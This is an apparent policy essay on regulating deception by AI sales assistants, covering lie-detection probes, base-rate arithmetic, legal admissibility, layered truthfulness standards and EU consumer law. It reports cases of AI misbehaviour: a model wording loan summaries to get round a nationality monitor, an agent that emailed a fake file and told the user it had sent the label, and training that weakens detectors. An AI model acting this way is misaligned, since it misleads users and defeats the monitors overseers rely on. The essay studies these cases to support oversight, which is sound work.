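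Behaviour alone often doesn't show where a model belongs on this scale. Smith and colleagues describe a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training data rewarded a bias against certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from those countries in more critical language. It may have planned to get around the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some names. Smith and colleagues think the habit is the likelier explanation in such a narrow task. An auditor of the car assistant faces a very similar problem.

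Role play adds to the uncertainty, because a model that treats a scene as fiction may not be trying to fool anybody. In one test, a model plays a guard who must hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues showed the model prompts from the same test and asked who had probably written them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

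Prompts can also change what a model represents as true. Gemini insisted that it was Qwen, a rival model, when its instructions said so, and it was very hard to persuade otherwise. If it had adopted that belief, the false statement was a mistake rather than a lie. A car dealer's assistant instructed that "all our cars are mechanically sound" might be in the same position, and a probe for knowing falsehoods could then detect nothing while the assistant misinformed customers. Evans and colleagues raised a version of this problem when they rejected a test based only on belief.

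Observers usually explain an action by combining a belief with a desire, and they can work out one if they know the other. Biologists, for example, can guess that an animal wants food or safety. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and a chatbot that only talks takes few actions that could contradict its words. Smith and colleagues think that agents, which use tools and change files, may provide better evidence.

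Researchers avoid some of these difficulties by leaving intent out of their labels. Hopkins and colleagues told their AI judge not to infer intent, but their instructions also defined omission as "deliberately" leaving out important information. About a quarter of the labels changed after the judge reviewed them. The contest that EleutherAI entered also ignored intent, and EleutherAI objects that such definitions can count sarcasm as lying. In one example from *Liars' Bench*, a model announced that it was about to give a deceptive answer and then said that Ankara is in Luxembourg. That answer could not deceive anyone, and a detector that learns from such examples may not be learning about deception.

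### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose 1% of conversations are deceptive, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of 10,000 conversations, 100 are deceptive and the detector catches 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 80 of its 575 flags, or about 14%, are correct.

share of flags that are correct = (detection rate × prevalence) / (detection rate × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

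| Share of conversations that are deceptive | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 1% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 89% |
| 10% | 5% | 64% |
| 50% | 5% | 94% |

In every row, the detector is assumed to catch 80% of deceptive conversations. Under the first row's assumptions, it would flag 57,500 of a chatbot's million daily conversations, so nobody could reasonably penalise a company based on a flag alone.

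A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it also catches 80% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If its errors are unrelated to the first detector's, 72% of the conversations that both flag are deceptive. If it repeats half of the first detector's false alarms, only 21% are. Two probes trained on similar data could easily share that many false alarms, for instance if both react to role play.

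### Who could run the test

An outside auditor can run probes on a model whose parameters are public. For most commercial systems, the developer would have to give her access, which Brundage and colleagues found outside assessors rarely get. The car dealer couldn't give her access if he rents the model from another company.

The developer could run the probe and report the result, but the auditor would depend on the developer's training data and choice of cut-off. She could check the developer's results by slipping in conversations for which she already knows the answer. The developer can usually recompute the activations later if it keeps the transcript and the exact version of the model, so a rule requiring it to preserve both would keep this evidence available after a complaint.

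Replaying a transcript through a different model is not a substitute for examining the model that wrote it. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations from AI agents that handle everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, through GLM-4.7-Flash, a model whose parameters are public. They trained separate probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording. Such probes may help to find suspicious conversations, but they read the activations of the model that processes the transcript, not the one that wrote it, so they don't show what the writer intended.

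*AgentDecept* has a labelling method that is more useful to auditors. An AI judge compares what an agent told the user with a timed record of what its tools had returned. It finds concealment only if the agent already had an important fact and left it out of a report that called for it. In one task, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It created a text file with the original name, emailed that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. The record shows that the agent had received the error before it made the claim. Likewise, if a log showed that the car assistant had retrieved both repairs before it mentioned the inspection, an auditor could rule out a failed search without access to activations. Zhang and colleagues say that their labels concern what an agent reported, not its subjective intent.

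### Legal weight

Courts do not appear to have decided how much weight to give a probe's score as evidence of intent. American federal judges would probably start from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told them to consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested a technique, how often it errs and whether specialists generally accept it. Researchers have tested probes, but the error rates vary so much between kinds of lie that an expert could not give a reliable figure for a new case. In the closest precedent, *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Court upheld a rule that kept polygraph results out of military trials and noted that there was no consensus on whether the polygraph is reliable.

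A probe examines the model, but laws that require intent are concerned with the intent of a person or a company, and consumer law often doesn't require intent. If the dealer told the assistant never to mention repairs, that instruction is much better evidence against him than anything in the activations. If he gave no such instruction, proof that the model aimed to mislead would not prove that he did, although it might show that he was careless in deploying it.

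Internal evidence would matter most when a company claims that a misleading reply was a random error. Finding that the assistant internally represented the repairs as something it had left out would count against that claim. So would a clear result from an experiment that changed the incentives, as Taylor and Bergen's did.

### The case for using it as corroboration

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak hope for lie detectors. The strong hope is that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that it has no hidden goal. The weak hope is that a detector could be one of several tools, and so would need to provide only a moderate signal. They consider the strong hope well out of reach and the weak one plausible. The better results in *Telling FIBS* make the weak hope more credible, but the strong one remains out of reach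 because the probes still missed lies that depended on the active persona.

The base-rate calculation supports the same view. If the auditor was scanning conversations at random, a flag from the detector with 80% detection and 5% false alarms is probably wrong. But suppose the log shows that the assistant had information about the repairs, the incentive test shows that it dodges the question mainly when a sale is at stake, and the auditor now sees a 50% chance that the evasion was deliberate rather than a habit. The same flag raises that probability to 94%.

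That figure depends on error rates measured on similar cases, and no such measurements exist for misleading truths in sales conversations. If the detector caught only 40% of deliberate evasions and flagged 20% of habitual ones, a flag would raise the probability that an evasion was deliberate from 50% to 67%. A clean result would lower it only to 43%, so it shouldn't clear the assistant. Training a model against a detector can also weaken the detector, and Cooney and colleagues did not test theirs under such training.

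Reading the transcript may supply much of the same evidence as looking inside the model. In the contest, where most lies were checkable claims, EleutherAI's best method without internal data ranked lies above honest replies 92.6% of the time on average. With internal signals added, the figure was 94.5%. EleutherAI also gave judges 120 conversations in which a model replied, in identical words, that it didn't know the answer to a trivia question. In half of them, it did know. The judges still ranked the false denials above the true ones 66% to 76% of the time, apparently by estimating which answers a similar model would know.

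That shortcut wouldn't work for a dealer's private records, and a judge with the same blind spots as the model being audited would miss lies that both had learned to repeat. *Telling FIBS* tested models developed in China on politically sensitive questions, which they sometimes answer falsely. Its probes ranked the false answers above the truthful ones at least 98% of the time on all but the smallest model. If an auditor's only available judges shared that training, she would have good reason to want the internal evidence, and she could use it to decide which answers to check against independent sources.

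## Combining an enforced truth requirement with softer norms against deception

A regulator who can't prove what an AI system was aiming at can still vary the penalty for what she can prove. She could fine companies for clear falsehoods and respond to misleading truths with something milder, such as a published finding. This scheme combines an enforced minimum standard against falsehoods, or truth floor, with broader norms against deception. Evans and colleagues leave room for these norms, since they call preventing falsehoods a good first step.

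### The car sale under a layered scheme

Suppose the regulator responsible for AI sales assistants has four tools. She fines companies for severe negligent falsehoods. She enforces a few disclosure duties, including a duty to mention any recorded fault when a buyer asks about that kind of fault. A panel reviews a sample of conversations for misleading replies. The panel's findings determine each assistant's rating, and the dealer has to display that rating beside the chat window.

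| What the assistant tells a buyer who asks about engine trouble | Ban on falsehoods | Disclosure duty | Panel review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, never" | Breach | Breach | Unnecessary |
| "That car passed its inspection in March" | No breach | Breach | Probably misleading |
| "I don't discuss repairs on any of our cars" | No breach | Breach | Probably not misleading |
| Both repairs, then a true story about a driver who hesitated and lost a similar car | No breach | No breach | Depends on what readers conclude |

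An auditor needs only the transcript and the service history to check the ban and the disclosure duty. The disclosure duty also forbids refusing to answer, which Evans and colleagues' standard would allow. Losing the right to stay silent seems to matter little when the secret is a recorded fault in a car that is on sale. It would matter more for a medical or legal assistant that holds other people's secrets.

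Only the panel can deal with the story about the hesitant driver. Each quarter it might draw 100 conversations in which a buyer asked about a fault, and send ordinary readers the 30 that look most evasive. At about 70 readers per conversation and $5 a reading, this would cost $10,500 a quarter. If the panel uses the readers' answers to judge 20 of the 100 conversations misleading, the 95% range for the assistant's true rate is roughly 13% to 29%, so a rival with 28 may be no worse. The regulator should therefore publish broad grades rather than league tables.

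Milder sanctions do less damage when the panel makes a mistake, which matters because judges often disagree about what is misleading. If one finding in ten is mistaken and each finding carries a $50,000 fine, companies that misled nobody would pay an average of $50,000 for every ten findings. A published finding would hurt them too, but the panel can correct it.

Evans and colleagues suggest that such a scheme could also include organisations that test systems already in use by trying to get them to say false things, then publish the results. They compare these organisations to existing consumer protection bodies. Such testers would make it harder for a dealer to certify one assistant and run another, and would find cases for adjudicators. They could look for misleading replies in the same way.

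### Asking the assistant what the auditors would say

Truthfulness amplification uses the enforced truth requirement to support the softer norms against deception. A buyer who distrusts the assistant's inspection reply can ask it, "Would the AI Auditors judge that you were misleading me?" The AI Auditors are an independent firm that Evans and colleagues imagine. It is hard to determine whether the buyer was misled, but the assistant only has to predict what the firm would decide. Evans and colleagues argue that if the firm has a well-established public record, one answer is clearly truthful and the other is a negligent falsehood.

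This only works if the auditors' past rulings are fairly consistent. If they have called 19 of 20 similar evasions misleading, a confident "no" is almost certainly false. If they have called 11 of 20 misleading, no confident answer is justified, and a truthful assistant would have to say that the auditors could go either way. That would still be useful to the buyer, since few people would rely on a reply that independent reviewers might well call misleading.

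The auditors would also need to keep judging real conversations in which users have asked the question, to check whether systems predict the verdicts correctly. They could take 200 of these conversations a month, judge them without seeing the assistant's predictions, and compare their verdicts with those predictions.

Other follow-up questions are harder to check. Evans and colleagues call questions such as "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?" self-regarding, because the answer describes the system itself. Without reliable ways to read a model's internals, an evaluator has only indirect evidence of whether such answers are true. A question about the auditors avoids most of this difficulty, because it concerns a verdict reached outside the system.

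Follow-up questions can also catch honest mistakes. Suppose the assistant misreads service records 10% of the time. If a buyer asks about engine repairs in three different ways and the errors are independent, all three answers will be wrong only 0.1% of the time. But if the dealer never loaded the repair history, all three answers will be wrong however she words the questions.

The method works only if the assistant answers, and an assistant that refused to discuss the auditors would still comply with a literal-truth standard. Evans and colleagues hope that refusing would look suspicious enough that most systems would answer, and say that people would need to distrust any that didn't. A regulator could rely less on users' suspicion by requiring assistants to answer this question, which would add another disclosure duty that is easy to check.

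### What it would cost the dealer to admit it

If few buyers ask about the auditors, an honest "yes" does little to change the dealer's incentives. With the invented sales figures used earlier, if 1% of buyers ask and the assistant always admits the truth, the inspection reply still earns about $447 per question, compared with $200 for a full account.

The regulator could make each admission count against the assistant's rating. The full account would become the more profitable reply only if each admission cost the dealer at least $24,750 in lost business. But a penalty that large would give an assistant trained for profit good reason to falsely answer "no". If adjudicators catch one false denial in 100, the fine for a false denial would have to exceed $2.5 million to make admitting the truth more profitable.

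Those sums fall quickly if more people ask the question. If testers posing as buyers raised the share of conversations that include it to 10%, an admission would have to cost only about $2,250, and the fine for a false denial could fall to $250,000. Amplification therefore works better when testers do it routinely than when the public is advised to do it.

Critics of truthfulness standards reach a similar view, because a system that knows its users well can give misleading replies only to people who won't ask. It is unclear how much a system gains this way. Jones and Bergen note that language models can adapt to a user's writing style and ask questions to learn more about her, but that some studies find only a limited advantage from tailoring messages to individuals.

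Certifiers can instead ask the question themselves, posing as an anxious first-time buyer, a mechanic or a buyer in a hurry. Unless the assistant recognised the test, it could not limit its evasions to people who don't ask. The critics concede that even a low detection rate may be enough if the penalties are high.

The critics doubt, though, that certifiers could cover everything that matters to users. A certifier who claimed to do so would have to know what is important to everybody, which the critics point out is uncomfortably close to deciding what *should* be important to them. That is a good reason to limit the auditors' question to the subject the user raised.

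### The European Union's three layers

European consumer law has used a layered design for two decades. The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, covers what businesses tell consumers. Its bottom layer is a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The middle layer has tests for misleading and aggressive practices, and the top layer is a general clause against conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort consumers' decisions.

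An enforcer who finds a blacklisted practice doesn't have to show that it affected anyone. The first entries in the European Union's blacklist include falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct and displaying a quality mark without authorisation, so a dealer who put a fake "certified truthful" badge on his chatbot would automatically be in breach. According to the preamble, the European Union listed these practices to provide greater legal certainty.

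The middle layer would deal with the inspection reply. Article 6 of the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive*, reproduced by Deceptive Patterns, covers practices that are likely to deceive the average consumer "even if the information is factually correct". An enforcer must also show that the practice is likely to lead the consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as buying the car.

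This test applies to false statements as well. "No, never" is false information about the car, but it breaches Article 6 only if it is also likely to affect a buyer's decision. The directive bans only its listed practices outright, so most false statements face the same test as misleading truths. An enforced truth requirement for AI would be broader, because it would penalise a severe falsehood whether or not it mattered to the sale.

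The directive is stricter in another respect. In 2013, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian travel agency that had advertised exclusive access to certain hotels, which had promised it exclusivity and then broken the promise. The court held that the false claim could be misleading even if the agency had taken every care. Under a ban on negligent falsehoods, the agency would probably have had a defence.

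The directive also partly addresses how to judge replies aimed at vulnerable people. When a practice affects a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable in a way the trader could foresee, enforcers assess it from the perspective of an average member of that group. EU Monitor lists age, infirmity and naivety among the reasons for this protection. A panel of first-time buyers could therefore judge a reply that the assistant gave to a first-time buyer, without having to reconstruct that buyer's beliefs.

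### How well the directive has worked

The evidence on results is discouraging. TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* reports that, according to the European Commission, more than 80% of popular e-commerce websites and mobile apps contain manipulative marketing tactics, which cost consumers an estimated €10.3 billion a year. But we can't tell from these figures whether Europe would do better or worse with only the blacklist or only the general clause.

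In its reviews, the Commission has mostly attributed the law's problems to enforcement and changing technology. Lawmakers strengthened enforcement after a 2017 review found shortcomings, as a 2024 report on the Council of the EU's website describes. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a further review in 2024 concluded that the main consumer directives were still fit for purpose in principle but were becoming less effective against manipulative design, personalisation and similar practices.

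The blacklist's rigidity probably contributed. Changing the list requires revising the directive, which takes years, while a shop can redesign its checkout page in an afternoon. General tests cover new tactics in the meantime, but enforcers have to prove each case.

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act that would keep the same layers. Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* reports that the proposal keeps the general prohibition and the tests for misleading and aggressive practices, and expands the list of practices that are always illegal. It would also add nearly twenty fairly specific obligations, by EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's count. In effect, the Commission is writing specific rules for practices that enforcers have often handled under the general tests. A layered scheme should add such rules as new practices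 of this kind become common.

The same package would give the Commission direct powers to investigate large cross-border cases and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. National authorities currently do most of this work. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

The EU Digital Fairness Act would address AI only marginally. Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) reports that consumers would have a right to reach a human in customer service, and clear rights when an AI agent buys things for them. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the act would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved. The car assistant's reply would still fall mainly under the general test for misleading practices.

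### How tax law stops people exploiting precise rules

Tax authorities face a problem much like displacement, because taxpayers study precise rules to get around them. In 1928, Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell shares her company owned without paying tax on a dividend. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it and dissolved it within days, so that the shares came to her as part of a corporate "reorganisation". Each step matched the words of the statute. The US Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the second company never had a business purpose.

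American courts developed such rulings into the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Apart from any effect on federal income tax, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it. The penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts. A regulator of AI could copy this by doubling the penalty when a buyer asks an assistant whether it misled them and it denies having done so.

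David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, defended this combination in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Precise rules always treat some unusual transactions wrongly. In most areas of law this does little harm because the transactions are rare, but in tax, people discover the mistake and rearrange their affairs to benefit from it, so the rare transaction becomes common. Lawmakers who respond by adding rules complicate the code and create new gaps. An open-ended standard behind the rules lets them keep the rules simple.

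His argument applies with some force to AI sales assistants. A regulator might leave true but misleading statements out of a rule because few human sellers rely on them. An assistant trained on millions of conversations could find that gap and use it every day. An open-ended standard against misleading buyers makes looking for gaps less profitable, even if the regulator seldom enforces it.

In the United Kingdom, the tax authority must seek an opinion from an independent advisory panel before it can apply the general anti-abuse rule of 2013. Courts don't have to follow the opinion but must take it into account. The rule applies only if nobody could reasonably regard what the taxpayer did as a reasonable course of action. A panel reviewing AI replies could use a similar test and rule against a reply only if no reasonable reader would defend it as a fair answer. That would reduce wrong findings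 against replies but let borderline ones through.

How much avoidance these doctrines prevent is hard to tell, because a scheme that an adviser abandons leaves no record. Tax authorities also have an advantage over a chatbot regulator, because they can usually compare the legal form of a transaction with the money that changed hands, while a panel must compare a reply with what readers came to believe.

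### Whether current AI safety rules cover honesty

Recent rules for advanced AI deal mainly with catastrophic harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition does not cover an assistant that misleads a car buyer.

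The California law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Lawmakers were thus willing to prohibit true but misleading statements by companies on a narrow subject, though they did not extend the prohibition to what the models tell users.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer. It lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that signatories must assess, and its description of that risk mentions deception and personalised targeting. But it focuses on manipulation of large populations and of people who make high-stakes decisions, so an evaluator following the code would look for influence campaigns before looking at sales talk.

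The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier developers concentrate on safety and security, but they could also help a scheme for honesty. An evaluator with access to a developer's training records could check whether the developer rewarded a sales assistant for keeping buyers from asking about repairs, if that question were added to the evaluator's instructions.

### Whether the floor becomes a ceiling

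Companies may treat the enforced minimum as all that society expects of them. A dealer whose assistant never states a falsehood could advertise that it "meets the national truthfulness standard" and cite its certificate in response to every complaint about the inspection reply. Judges and journalists might accept this, especially if they don't know how little the certificate covers.

A legislature can prevent the legal part of this problem by stating that compliance with the ban on falsehoods is no defence to a claim of misleading conduct. Similarly, under the European directive, a practice can be unfair even if it is not on the blacklist. The regulator can also forbid companies to mention the certificate without the rating. If the panel finds that the certified assistant misleads a fifth of the buyers who ask about faults, the dealer would have to show that figure beside the certificate.

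A voluntary standard is easier to avoid. Developers could refuse to join, and the critics give them a respectable excuse. The ban penalises falsehoods by severity and ignores harm, so a company can say that it prefers to reduce harm directly and can't in good conscience follow a rule that gets in the way. Competing certifiers could also offer easier tests. The critics expect the winning standards to be those that appeal to users and companies, which won't always be the most truthful.

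Evans and colleagues suggest that a platform owner could solve this within its own market, for example by admitting only certified systems to its app store. This would protect users even if they never looked at a certificate. But the owner would also choose the standard, and might not want a strict one for its own assistant.

### Whether softer norms have any force

Published ratings affect behaviour only if customers notice them and the raters are independent. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined this result in 2019 with better data, and it did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began, and neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their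 grading showed the same apparent improvement.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives more reason for optimism about independent checks. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on a trial that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. But the pollution limit was already law, so the trial shows that better audits strengthen a binding rule and provides less evidence about ratings that carry no penalty.

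Dealers should therefore not fund the panel that reviews them, and repeated bad findings should have consequences. If an assistant gets the lowest grade twice, the regulator could require it to disclose all recorded faults in every conversation, whether or not buyers ask. This would penalize the dealer through lost sales, without the regulator having to prove intent or calculate a fine. The regulator could also base new disclosure rules on the panel's findings. For example, if the panel finds 40 assistants using the story of the hesitant driver, the regulator can write a rule about such stories.

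For now, this combination would work better for sales, where records settle the facts, than for politics. Any government would want to control a panel that rated chatbots on whether they mislead people about immigration. Using ratings instead of fines helps less here than it seems to, because developers who fear a bad rating will still change their systems, possibly to match the official view.

### Showing users what the standard misses

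Certification can also lead people to trust true but misleading statements that nobody checked. Evans and colleagues reply that users should take extra precautions when the stakes are high. Critics answer that this works only if users realise the stakes are high, and a buyer who has just read a truthfulness certificate may not realise it.

The critics' remedy is to teach users the limits of the standard, and they consider a paragraph in the documentation nowhere near enough. Ideally, every user would be misled in some harmless setting, find out afterwards, and remember how it felt. They propose interactive demonstrations, games, and well-funded public competitions to find the worst manipulation that still passes the current version of the standard. The examples collected would include replies that users complained about but the certifier passed, and cases where people noticed that they had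 acquired a strange new belief and couldn't say which system had caused it.

They would also demonstrate dangers that don't exist yet. Developers could give a system an artificial advantage, such as information about the user that it would normally have to guess, and show people how well it then misleads them. This would give users some idea of what to expect from later systems.

For the car assistant, the demonstration could take two minutes. Before her first conversation, a buyer would question a practice assistant about an imaginary car and decide whether its engine was sound. The practice assistant would say only true things, and the screen would then show her the two repairs. In the earlier example, enforcement reduced harm if trust rose to 0.6 instead of 0.7, so the demonstration would need to change trust only by a fairly small amount. Ideally, the buyer would still believe that the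 car had passed its inspection but would stop concluding that its engine had been fine.

Nobody seems to have tested such a lesson on users of AI systems. In a simple trial, researchers would randomly assign buyers to see a certificate, a certificate with the demonstration, or neither, and then measure their beliefs about cars with known histories. They should check whether the demonstration also makes people distrust honest answers, because a buyer who believes nothing gets no benefit from the assistant. They should measure again after a few months, since the lesson's effect may fade.

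A certifier has little reason to run these demonstrations, since its business depends on people trusting its certificate. The critics would be fairly surprised if one did, and they expect users to use their own AI tools to filter what other systems tell them. A regulator could make the demonstration a condition of displaying the certificate, just as tobacco companies must print health warnings on cigarette packets. It could also have the panel choose the examples from its own findings, so that certifiers couldn't pick tricks nobody would fall for.
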